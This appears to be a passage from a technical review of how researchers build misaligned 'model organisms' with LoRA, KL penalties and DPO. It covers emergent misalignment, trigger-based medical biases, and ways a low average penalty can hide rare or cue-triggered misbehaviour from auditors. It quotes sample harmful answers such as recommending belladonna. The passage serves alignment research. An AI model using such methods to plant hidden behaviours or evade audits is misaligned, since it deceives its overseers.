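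A language model scored how strongly each organism showed its behaviour, from 0 to 100. Qwen3-14B averaged 60.9 with direct training and 53.6 with grafting, compared with 24.5 for the original assistant. The drop from grafting was much larger for Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged 74.6 with direct training and 42.5 with grafting, compared with 27.2 for the original. So an adapter can work on a version of the model it was not trained on, but its effect may be much weaker.

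The documents mentioned invented companies and other entities as if they were real, and direct training on them had the surprising side effect of making the models more inclined to believe in unrelated fictional things. When Nutter and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B whether Harry Potter was real or fictional, the original assistant gave "real" a probability of 1%. The average was 55% for the directly trained organisms and 25% for the grafted ones, and all of these changes came from low-rank adapters.

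### Broad misalignment from a single rank-1 adapter

The smallest adapter known to have caused emergent misalignment is a rank-1 adapter trained by Turner and colleagues. They attached it to one matrix in layer 24 of a 48-layer Qwen model with 14 billion parameters (Ed Turner and Anna Soligo, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*). The dimensions of that matrix imply that the adapter has about 19,000 trainable parameters. Training it on bad advice made the model's answers to the eight standard questions misaligned 9.5% of the time when the advice was about extreme sports, 16% when it was about medicine and 21.5% when it was about finance. More than 99.5% of the answers were still coherent.

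At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, so the adapter adds

$$\gamma\,(a \cdot x)\, b$$

to the output of the matrix. The direction $b$ is always the same, and only the amount, $a \cdot x$, depends on the input. The matrix in question, the feed-forward down-projection, writes directly into the residual stream, the running total of internal state that each layer reads and adds to. If $b$ pushes the model towards harmful advice, the behaviour stays within medicine only if $a \cdot x$ is close to zero for other subjects. Training on medical examples alone gives little reason for that to happen. This explanation fits the result, although the misalignment rates by themselves cannot confirm it.

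An adapter with few trainable parameters can still change a model substantially. Turner and Soligo raised both the learning rate and the scaling factor to get this result, so the adapter could make a large change in its one direction.

They also considered the opposite possibility, that LoRA causes broad misalignment because its restriction prevents the model from learning anything more specific. This cannot be the only cause, because full fine-tuning also produced broad misalignment. After one pass through the data, up to 36% of the fully fine-tuned Qwen model's answers were misaligned, while a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model needed three passes to reach 10%. The difference between 36% and 21.5% does not show that training more parameters makes misalignment broader, because the runs were not matched for how strongly they changed the model.

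cds-jb's organism is half of a pair that allows a better comparison. Its twin has the same data and the same adapter settings, and the only difference is the penalty on divergence in the training of the narrow one. On the eight general questions, with 50 answers to each, the broad model gave misaligned answers 23.8% of the time and the narrow one 3.8%. The narrow model still gave misaligned answers to 32.2% of questions reframed around medicine. Since the adapters have the same number of parameters, something else must decide how far the behaviour spreads.

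A low rank is also unlikely to stop a model from picking up unwanted habits along with the behaviour. Thinking Machines found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the dataset exceeded their capacity. Even at rank 1, an adapter covering all the weight matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. cds-jb's training set has 7,049 examples, and an adapter of that size seems unlikely to have the capacity to learn the harmful advice but not the style of the examples.

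### LoRA against full fine-tuning on forgetting

A more modest claim is that LoRA does less damage than full fine-tuning to what a model already knows. The usual evidence is a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less". They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics and measured forgetting by its average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. After training on programming questions and answers, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% and the rank-64 LoRA model 50.9%.

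Biderman and colleagues recognised that LoRA may cause less forgetting because the model learns less, so they also compared how much forgetting each method caused for a given amount of learning. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on programming problems and still caused less forgetting. For training on mathematics questions and answers, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. The study therefore did not show that LoRA is always better for preserving a model's existing abilities.

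*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) compared the two methods by training RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on six classification tasks until both methods were equally accurate. LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning. But with other choices of $\alpha$ and learning rate, LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning, at nearly the same accuracy on the task.

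"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" traced much of LoRA's forgetting to "intruder dimensions". Any matrix can be broken down into directions ranked by how strongly it amplifies them. After LoRA training, some of the strongest directions were unlike any in the original matrix, which almost never happened with full fine-tuning. Shrinking these new directions after training restored much of the model's ability to predict ordinary text, with little loss on the new task. This intervention is stronger evidence that intruder dimensions cause forgetting than a correlation alone would be.

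Liu, Wang and Zhang's *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) is the most direct challenge to the 2024 finding. They trained GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B at many learning rates and also evaluated GPT-2 at intermediate points in training. For every GPT-2 model trained with LoRA, there was a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Llama-2-7B gave a similar result on mathematics. Full fine-tuning had this advantage when it used the same optimiser as pretraining.

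Liu and colleagues also reproduced the earlier result. Biderman and colleagues had compared the methods using the learning rate at which each learned best, and at those settings LoRA does forget less. But lowering the learning rate makes full fine-tuning both learn less and forget less. This may also help explain why equal accuracy is not a sufficient control, because two runs can reach the same accuracy in different ways, one of which does more damage.

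Other recent comparisons also depend on the settings:

- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, another small older model, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but final accuracy was also higher with full fine-tuning, at 64.5% against 59.5%. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA tended to forget more when they trained on tasks in sequence.
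- *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train few parameters. LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, with a small-capacity adapter on Qwen, an unusually high learning rate made it forget the most.
- *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting by adding a regulariser to LoRA, so the adapter alone had not prevented all the forgetting that could be avoided.

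These results transfer only partly to model organisms. Biderman and colleagues' question-and-answer datasets had 73 million and 103 million tokens, far more than a few thousand demonstrations of a behaviour. Most of the studies also measured accuracy or prediction of ordinary text, and neither would reveal that a chat model had begun to give bad financial advice. The change in individual token probabilities is a closer measure. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review, cites evidence that LoRA shifts these probabilities less than full fine-tuning does in instruction training, but also that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate. Somebody choosing between the two methods for an organism would therefore need to try several learning rates with each and compare models that show the target behaviour equally often.

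## The divergence penalty against the original model

An adapter restricts how the weights can change, but the SFT loss still has no term for what the model does outside the training responses. Researchers can add one, usually a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's next-token probabilities move away from the original model's. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

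### KL divergence in two directions

For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same tokens, the divergence from $p$ to $q$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio $\ln(p(v)/q(v))$ over tokens $v$ drawn from $p$. It is zero if $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural.

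Suppose a user asks what to cook and the model's next token can only be "soup", "pasta" or "risotto". Training on Italian food has moved some probability from "soup" to the other two.

| Token | Original | Trained | Term, original to trained | Term, trained to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 | −0.1682 |
| pasta | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 | 0.1216 |
| risotto | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
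| Total | | | 0.0851 | 0.0920 |

The totals differ because each direction weights the log-ratios by a different distribution. Even divergences as small as these add up over a reply. If the original model wrote 100 tokens with a divergence of 0.085 nats at each position, the text would typically be about 5,000 times as probable under the original model as under the trained one.

The direction of the divergence matters more when a token's probability falls to almost zero or rises from almost zero. Suppose training cuts the probability of "soup" from 0.1 to 0.001 and the probabilities of the other tokens rise in proportion. The divergence is 0.37 nats from original to trained but only 0.10 from trained to original. If training instead raises "submarine" from 0.001 to 0.1, the two figures are reversed.

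Researchers often call the original-to-trained direction forward KL and the other reverse KL. Forward KL most heavily penalises losing tokens that the original model used. Reverse KL most heavily penalises producing tokens that the original hardly ever used, so it guards more directly against mentions of submarines in an answer about tax. However, reverse KL penalises a loss of variety only lightly. If the original model chose equally among ten dishes and the trained model always names the same one, reverse KL is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, while forward KL is infinite.

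For small changes, the two directions of the divergence give nearly the same value, which grows roughly with the square of the change. Halfway between the two distributions in the table, at 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the forward divergence is 0.023 nats, about a quarter of its full value. A KL penalty is therefore very small for slight drift and much larger for large departures.

### The loss and one training step

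Let $p_0$ be the original model's distribution and $p_\theta$ the trained model's. With forward KL, the full loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{anchor}}} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{anchor}}$ is the anchor set (the prompts and responses on which the program compares the two models), and $N$ is the number of response tokens in it. Reverse KL swaps $p_0$ and $p_\theta$.

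The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the loss on the target responses must fall to offset a given divergence from the original model. For the narrow medical-advice organism, cds-jb used a weight of 0.658. If every anchor position shifted as much as the cooking example, the penalty would be 0.658 × 0.085, or 0.056. The shift would lower the full loss only if it reduced the loss on the target responses by more than 0.056 nats per token.

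A training step with an adapter might begin by running the model with the adapter on over a batch of target examples and computing the SFT loss. The program then switches the adapter off, runs the model on a batch of anchor text and records the original model's probabilities at every response position. It switches the adapter back on, runs the same anchor text again, computes the average divergence between the two sets of probabilities and multiplies it by $\lambda$. Finally, it adds the two losses and computes the gradient with respect to the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$, the only parameters that the step changes.

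One copy of the model thus serves as both the trained model and the reference. A second copy of a 14-billion-parameter model would take up another 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Full fine-tuning has no adapter to switch off, so it needs that second copy or stored probabilities computed in advance.

For forward KL, the slope of the divergence at one position with respect to a token's raw score $z_v$ is

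$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)}{\partial z_v} = p_\theta(v) - p_0(v)$$

In the cooking example, this is −0.2 for "soup" and +0.1 for both "pasta" and "risotto", so a step pushes "soup" up and the other two down. The slopes of reverse KL are −0.21 for "soup", +0.09 for "pasta" and +0.12 for "risotto", so it pushes harder against "risotto", whose probability had doubled.

The forward slope has the same form as the SFT slope, with the original model's probabilities replacing the 1 for the target token and the 0 for all others. The anchor text therefore provides contexts for the comparison rather than targets, and the penalty is lowest when the trained model predicts exactly what the original model would in those contexts. Replies written by Claude could serve as anchors for a Llama model without pulling it towards Claude's wording. Sheshadri and colleagues used the ordinary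 conversations in AuditBench as SFT targets, which does pull the model towards Claude's wording.

The SFT loss alone determines the first update, because the two models start out identical and the gradient of the divergence between them is zero. The penalty starts to pull the model back toward the original only once training has changed it.

### Which text to compare the models on

A KL penalty protects different behaviours depending on the text researchers apply it to. They can apply it to conversations unrelated to the target behaviour, to prompts close to the target domain that lack the trigger, or to the target responses themselves.

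General conversations are natural anchors if the worry is that bad medical advice will spread to questions about money or boredom. They would help less with the medical models biased by the patient's age. In the earlier simplified calculation, training on young patients alone raised the shared parameter $b$ as well as the age effect $c$, and the rate of aggressive treatment for patients of other ages rose from 25% to 50%. If the anchors are recipes and small talk, this side effect adds nothing to the penalty, because no anchor is a medical case.

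With anchors made from cases with older patients, the shift from 25% to 50% would add a forward divergence of 0.13 nats per answer. The penalty would then hold $b$ near its old value, so the increase for young patients would have to come from $c$. This prediction comes from a two-parameter calculation, and a fair test would compare the two kinds of anchor in models with the same target rate.

Anchors of this kind serve much the same purpose as counterfactual examples, except that they preserve whatever the original model would have answered, including its mistakes and uncertainty, whereas counterfactual examples teach the medically correct answer.

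Close anchors also carry a risk, because if some of them contain the trigger, the penalty opposes the behaviour that the researchers want to implant. They can easily avoid this when the trigger is an age. When the trigger is medicine as a whole, the researchers have to decide whether a question about vitamins or tiredness belongs in the anchor set, and that decision helps define the target behaviour.

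### The Qwen3-14B medical-advice pair

Two models that cds-jb trained on bad medical advice show the effect general anchors can have. Both trained for one epoch on the same 7,049 examples in batches of 16, or about 440 updates. The broad model, *em-bad_medical-broad*, used only the SFT loss. The narrow model also used the KL penalty, computed on a separate anchor file of aligned general responses that Turner and colleagues had released with their own model organisms.

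The figures below come from the eight general questions and eight similar ones about medicine.

| Model | Misaligned answers, medical questions | Misaligned answers, general questions | Mean coherence, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-14B | 2.2% | 0.0% | |
| Broad twin (SFT only) | 43.5% | 23.8% | 92 out of 100 |
| Narrow twin (SFT and KL penalty) | 32.2% | 3.8% | 97 out of 100 |

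The penalty lowered the rate on general questions by 84% and the rate on medical questions by 26%. It therefore also weakened the target behaviour somewhat, even though none of the anchors were supposed to involve that behaviour.

cds-jb describes the models as a matched pair, and their data and settings do match, but their target rates do not. The narrow twin learned less of the bad advice, and a model that has learned less might spread it less for that reason alone. A useful control would be a plain SFT model stopped early, at the point where it gives misaligned answers to 32% of medical questions. If it still gave many more misaligned answers to general questions than the narrow twin, then the penalty must do more than weaken the training.

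The sample answers give some idea of what the percentages mean. Asked about ruling the world, the broad twin proposed abolishing competitive industries and removing all opposition. Asked about making a quick buck, the narrow twin first warned about law and ethics, then suggested quick methods "without worrying about the legality or ethics". Asked how to improve one's health, the broad twin recommended belladonna, a poisonous plant, for all aches and pains, and the narrow twin recommended eating a high-sugar diet and stopping exercise immediately. Both twins' medical advice is harmful, but the narrow twin's answer about money is confused and much less harmful.

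A rate of 3.8% is 15 answers out of 400. If all 15 came from one of the eight questions, the rate for that question would be 30%, so the average does not show that the model is safe to question on any given subject. Misalignment rates also shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, according to earlier work described in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). The gap between the twins is more reliable than either rate, since the same judge scored both with the same thresholds.

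Two other organisms suggest that the result is not limited to medicine. One gives dangerous advice about home repair (cds-jb, in *em-unsafe_diy-narrow*). It gave misaligned answers to 28.7% of questions in its domain and 0.3% of general questions, while its broad twin gave them to 19.8% of general questions. The 0.3% is a single answer, and cds-jb attributes rates below 2% to mistakes by the judge. The other organism gives bad advice about extreme heat and cold (cds-jb, in *em-bad_heat-narrow*). It gave misaligned answers to 40.8% of questions in its domain and to none of the general questions.

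The heat model had a different anchor file, but the home-repair model had the same file and weight as the medical one. Some subjects may be easier to contain than others. There was only one model for each subject, so ordinary variation between training runs could also explain part of the difference.

### A penalty on the target responses

The third place to apply a penalty is the target responses themselves, which requires no extra data. Wang and colleagues tried this on their medical-bias models. They suspected that DPO preserved medical knowledge better than SFT because DPO implicitly ties the model to the original, so they added an explicit tie to SFT, using a reverse KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 on all response tokens.

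A model passed if it met the thresholds for both the target rate and the off-trigger rate. The accuracy figures are averages over the models that passed, expressed as a share of the original model's accuracy on general medical questions.

| Bias | Passes, SFT | Passes, SFT with KL | Relative accuracy, SFT | Relative accuracy, SFT with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive treatment for young patients | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0.732 | 0.747 |
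| Low doses for Asian patients | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.908 | 0.911 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis diagnosis for women | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.841 | 0.832 |

With the penalty, more models passed for two of the biases, and accuracy hardly changed. DPO raised relative accuracy by roughly 0.09 to 0.12. Wang and colleagues concluded that the penalty helps install the behaviour but does not help preserve the rest of the model, and that KL alone does not explain DPO's advantage.

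The first half of that conclusion is doubtful because it depends on so few models. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained every SFT setting three times with different random seeds. Without the penalty, 9 of 36 age-bias models passed, as did 7 of 18 for the dosage bias and 8 of 18 for the arthritis bias. At those rates, plain SFT would average about 3 passes out of 12 for the age bias and 2 or 3 out of 6 for each of the others. The models with the penalty did about that well, so the apparent gain may reflect an unlucky set of plain SFT runs.

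The evidence on preservation is also limited. The SFT averages for the first two biases each come from one accepted model, and the 95% interval for the age bias with the penalty is 0.747 ± 0.235, so a moderate benefit or harm would have gone unnoticed.

There are also reasons to expect little from this version of the penalty. The training response in these models is just an answer choice, without any reasoning, so the penalty applies to exactly the prediction that the training is meant to change. It also opposes that change only weakly. Suppose the original model gives the aggressive option a probability $p_0$ of 0.25, and let $p$ be its probability when the SFT loss and the penalty are in balance. Wang and colleagues derive a general condition for this balance. For a single answer choice, it becomes

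$$\frac{1}{p} = \lambda \ln\!\left(\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the solution is $p \approx 0.9999$. Even a model that was completely certain of the aggressive option would have a penalty of only 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14 nats. Under forward KL the balance would be at

$$p = \frac{1 + \lambda p_0}{1 + \lambda}$$

which is 0.93 for the same weight. The same value of $\lambda$ can therefore be a real restraint in one direction and almost none in the other.

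A further reason can be inferred from the design, though Wang and colleagues did not test it: a penalty on target responses never applies to the prompts whose answers the researchers hope to protect. They measured preservation on general medical questions, a knowledge test, chat and mathematical reasoning, and the penalty covered none of these. The 500 counterfactual cases are a partial exception, since they lack the trigger but belong to the training data. If the extra passes were real, these cases might explain them, because keeping the model's answers to these cases steady would lower the off-trigger rate.

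But such a penalty can sometimes preserve the model's behaviour on prompts outside the training data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice and computed the penalty on the same text, also with a weight of 0.1. The penalty reduced general misalignment from 19.8% to 1.6%, and misalignment on medical questions from 51.7% to 35.8%. On their other three datasets (insecure code and harmful advice about law and security), it again removed at least 90% of the general misalignment, and 50% to 62% of the misalignment within the training domain. Each figure comes from a single training run.

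The two results are compatible if they concern different kinds of damage. In emergent misalignment, much the same change in the model probably produces both the bad medical advice and the bad general advice, so a penalty that limits the change on medical text also limits it elsewhere. A loss of medical knowledge need not come from a shared change like this. The amount of text also matters. Kaczér and colleagues trained on whole written answers, in which most tokens are ordinary prose, and the penalty could keep the model's predictions on all of that prose close to the original model's.

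The drawback is that the penalty discourages any large change in the training domain, harmful or not. Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model on algebra exercises in which the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Plain SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped operators. With the penalty, accuracy stayed between 0% and 1%, as it had been before training. The original model presumably assigned almost all the probability to the ordinary answers, so every correct new answer was a large departure. With the penalty, the model still learned to answer questions in Faroese, so unfamiliar material is not always a problem.

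For a model organism, this suggests that a penalty on the target responses suits behaviours that the original model already shows sometimes, such as a taste for risotto. Rules that contradict the original model's confident predictions would be much harder to implant.

### How strong the penalty should be

The most detailed comparison of penalty strengths is in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), which uses adapters for a different purpose. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues built detectors that flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is writing them. Each detector is a linear classifier that reads the model's internal state near the last layer. To make the detectors more accurate, the team also trained LoRA adapters in the layers below. They did not want the model's writing to change at all, so the adapted models are not model organisms,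 but the researchers faced the same problem of training one thing while leaving everything else alone.

Their loss is a weighted average, $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{probe}} + \lambda L_{\text{reg}}$, where $L_{\text{probe}}$ trains the detector and $L_{\text{reg}}$ protects the model. For $L_{\text{reg}}$, they compared KL divergence with an ordinary language-modelling loss, which rewards the model for predicting each next token of a text. $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1, and its values do not correspond to the weights of 0.1 and 0.658 above, partly because $L_{\text{reg}}$ is averaged with a different loss here.

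The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. They measured divergence on replies that the original model had written. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's reply to the original's, so 50% means equal quality. MMLU is a test of general knowledge. The detection score (AUC) is the chance that the detector ranks a random invented item above a random genuine one.

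| Protection | Divergence (nats per token) | Win rate | MMLU | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter, classifier only | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapter, none | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapter, language modelling, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapter, language modelling, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| Adapter, KL, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
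| Adapter, KL, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Without a divergence penalty, a model trained only to detect errors became clearly worse at conversation and lost more than seven points on MMLU. A KL penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ reduced the divergence from the original model by a factor of about 23 and restored both scores, while the detection score fell by only 0.004.

Obeso and colleagues found that, across the whole range of strengths, a stronger KL penalty steadily reduced the divergence and slightly worsened detection. The effect of the language-modelling loss was erratic. Raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the divergence from 0.050 to 0.061, even though the win rate and MMLU score improved. Obeso and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. That explanation fits the two losses, because a model can always lower the language-modelling loss by becoming more certain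 of the exact words in a text, which moves it away from the original, whereas the KL penalty is already at its minimum when the two models agree.

A low weight helped little with either method. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the KL penalty halved the divergence but left the win rate at 32.5%, no better than with no penalty. Adding a small penalty to a model organism as a precaution may therefore give almost no protection in ordinary conversation.

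With $\lambda = 0.9999$, the KL penalty makes up almost the entire loss, so the model should write much like the original and win about half the time. Its win rate was 46.3%, with a 90% interval that excludes 50%. Either extreme weights cause some other problem, or the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals, in which case the 52.8% in the table is not evidence of improvement.

In a few examples, Obeso and colleagues noticed a side effect of lightly protected adapters that none of these scores measures: models trained to detect invented facts had become more cautious in what they wrote. One gave a wrong name for a referee, as the original model did, but added that it could not confirm the answer. Nobody had trained it to express doubt. This change is welcome, but an organism could develop an equally unexpected behaviour that misleads an auditor.

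### Changes that a low average can hide

A KL penalty is an average over many positions, so a rare change barely affects it. Suppose an anchor set has 1,000 replies of 200 tokens each. In one of them, the original model begins with "No" with a probability of 0.99, and the trained model begins with "Yes" with the same probability. The divergence at that position is 4.5 nats, whichever direction the KL is computed in, but it adds only about 0.00002 nats to the average over all 200,000 positions. A drift of 0.001 nats at every position, which no reader would notice, raises the penalty over 40 times as much.

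The later words of that reply may add nothing to the penalty. The program compares the models on fixed text, so after the first word both are given the original "No" and the reasons that follow it, and they may well predict similar continuations. Somebody who asked the trained model would get "Yes" and an answer that follows from it. Researchers can look for such cases by listing the positions with the largest divergence as well as the mean.

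Changes can also depend on cues that no anchor contains, like the Python-string instruction that brought out misalignment in the code-trained models of Dubiński and colleagues. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a study from the same year showing that several apparent cures can leave misalignment hidden behind contextual triggers, including mixing in harmless data, further training on harmless data, and prompts that ask for the bad behaviour during training. A KL penalty anchored on general answers is a different method, but it has the same gap because its prompts also lack the cue. Test questions drawn from the same source as the anchors would conceal the problem, because the penalty has already pushed answers to such questions towards the original model's.

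Finally, the penalty compares only the models' predictions, and two models can make the same predictions from different internal states. In the hallucination detector work, the Llama model adapted with $\lambda = 0.5$ predicted almost the same tokens as the original, yet a linear classifier detected invented facts more accurately from its internal states (a score of 0.890, against 0.854 for the original). The classifier was equally simple in both cases, so the improvement must come from the adapters' changes to the states it reads. The model's last few layers, which had no adapters, turned these altered states into nearly the same predictions as before. An auditor who compares the two models' activations could therefore find clear traces of training in an organism whose replies match the original's.

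## Preference pairs, mixed-in chat data and merging

Researchers can also limit side effects by changing the training data or by adjusting the weights after training. Wang and colleagues tried three methods on their medical-bias models: training on preference pairs, mixing in ordinary chat data, and merging the finished model partway back towards the original. They recommend preference pairs and merging, and advise against chat data. Their evidence for preference pairs is good, but chat data had benefits as well as drawbacks, and merging helped little.

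### Building the medical models

The test cases come from about 17,400 multiple-choice questions in four medical benchmarks. For the age and dosage biases, a language model picked questions that posed the right kind of decision and rated every answer option from 1 to 5 for the biased quality, such as aggressiveness. Choosing the highest-rated option, or any option tied for highest, counted as biased.

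The benchmarks had few suitable cases for the other two triggers. Fewer than 50 questions offered rheumatoid arthritis as an answer, so the researchers added it as an option to other diagnostic questions. The questions seldom stated the patient's race, so the researchers added that as well. They used these partly edited real cases only for testing and had GPT-5.2 write the training cases.

At test time, the model was prompted to think step by step. The training answers contained no reasoning, so any reasoning it wrote had to come from the original model's behaviour.

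Wang and colleagues used five recipes: SFT and DPO, each with and without chat data, and DPO followed by merging. They varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and ran each setting with three random seeds. This produced 288 trained models and 315 merged versions, of which 163 met the thresholds for target and off-trigger rates. The scores below are averages over models that passed. A score of 1 means a model matches the original. The combined score is the plain average of five scores: general knowledge, medical accuracy, chat quality, naturalness of reasoning, and naturalness of activations.

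### The DPO loss

Let $y^+$ be the preferred answer in a pair and $y^-$ the rejected one. In cases with the trigger, the preferred answer is the biased one. In counterfactual cases, the original answer is preferred to the biased one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, defined the loss for one pair as

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \ln\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}$$

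where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, $p_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a constant that the researchers choose. The margin $m$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, compared with the original.

Suppose the original model gives the aggressive treatment a probability of 0.25 and the rejected option 0.60, and training changes these probabilities to 0.90 and 0.05. The margin rises from 0 to 3.77. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Wang and colleagues used, the loss falls only from 0.69 to 0.60.

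The original model appears in this formula because Rafailov and colleagues began with a different problem. They wanted the model that earns the highest average reward $r(x,y)$, minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence from the original. The solution is

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging it expresses the reward of an answer as $\beta \ln(p^*/p_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Rafailov and colleagues then assumed that the chance of preferring one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards, which leads directly to the DPO loss.

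*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly describes the KL constraint as implicit in using the original model as a reference. But the constraint is weak if the same answer is preferred every time, as the biased answer is for young patients. The loss then keeps falling as $m$ grows, so it has no minimum where training would settle. In the example above, the slope of the loss has shrunk by only about a tenth when the aggressive option reaches 90%. How far the model moves therefore depends heavily on the learning rate and on when training stops.

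DPO may protect the original model in another way. If each answer is a single token, the slopes of the loss with respect to the raw scores are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial z_{y^+}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial z_{y^-}} = +\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

and zero for every other token. SFT, by contrast, pushes down every alternative to the target. If two longer answers begin with the same words, those words also cancel out of the DPO loss, so it does not reward the model for copying their style.

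### The added likelihood term

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen with one-token answers and a single training prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" over ten runs fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and various forms of "Yes" became more probable.

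This is possible because a model computes the raw scores of all tokens from one internal vector, so it cannot set them independently. A token's score depends on how well the internal vector matches the token's own vector. Training moves the internal vector along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Subtracting cancels much of what the two words share, and the remaining direction may match a third word's vector better.

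Similar answers make the problem worse, which makes it harder to avoid when building model organisms. The answers in each of Szablewski and colleagues' baking pairs differ in a single fact, and answers that similar may be the riskiest. They still implanted their behaviours successfully, so the risk does not always materialise. Razin and colleagues found that removing the pairs with the most similar internal representations worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

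Wang and colleagues added the SFT term, following Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. The loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \mu\,\frac{\ln p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{T}$$

where $T$ is a length in tokens and $\mu$ sets the weight of the new term. Pang and colleagues had trained Llama 2 70B on school mathematics problems. After one round, its accuracy was 61.8% with plain DPO and 73.1% with the likelihood term. Without the term, the preferred solutions became less probable during training. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports better results with the term than without it, on a different task.

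The medical-bias models needed it as well. Each rate in this table is an average over all models trained with that setting, including those that failed.

| Bias | Weight μ | Target rate | Off-trigger rate | Passes | Replies with no readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive treatment | 0 | 17.3% | 15.0% | 1 of 12 | 43.3% |
| Aggressive treatment | 0.5 | 62.7% | 33.7% | 2 of 12 | 0.5% |
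| Low doses | 0 | 17.0% | 11.0% | 0 of 6 | 70.3% |
| Low doses | 0.5 | 64.7% | 26.0% | 5 of 6 | 1.7% |
| Arthritis diagnosis | 0 | 68.0% | 8.3% | 1 of 6 | 18.0% |
| Arthritis diagnosis | 0.5 | 85.7% | 2.3% | 6 of 6 | 0.7% |

Without the term, the age-bias models chose aggressive treatment less often than the original model, which chose it 29.6% of the time, mainly because many of their replies contained no answer. At learning rates of 0.00005 and above, models repeated one token or stopped after a few words. At lower learning rates, they wrote normally but did not learn the bias.

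The term produced a much clearer gain in usable models for the other two biases than for age bias. With age bias, it raised the off-trigger rate along with the target rate. The off-trigger rate averaged 33.7%, above the permitted 30%, so only 2 of 12 models passed.

The added term is the SFT loss on the preferred answer, so what Wang and colleagues call DPO is a mixture of DPO and SFT. The SFT term may dominate early in training. For a one-token answer that starts at a probability of 0.25, the SFT term contributes a slope of 0.5 × (0.25 − 1), or −0.375, with respect to the answer's raw score, while the DPO term contributes −0.05 × 0.5, or −0.025. The two become equal only when the answer's probability reaches about 0.95.

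### Medical accuracy after DPO and SFT

Among the models that passed, those trained with DPO kept much more of the original's accuracy on 100 general medical questions.

| Bias | Passes, SFT | Passes, DPO | Medical accuracy, SFT | Medical accuracy, DPO | Combined score, SFT | Combined score, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
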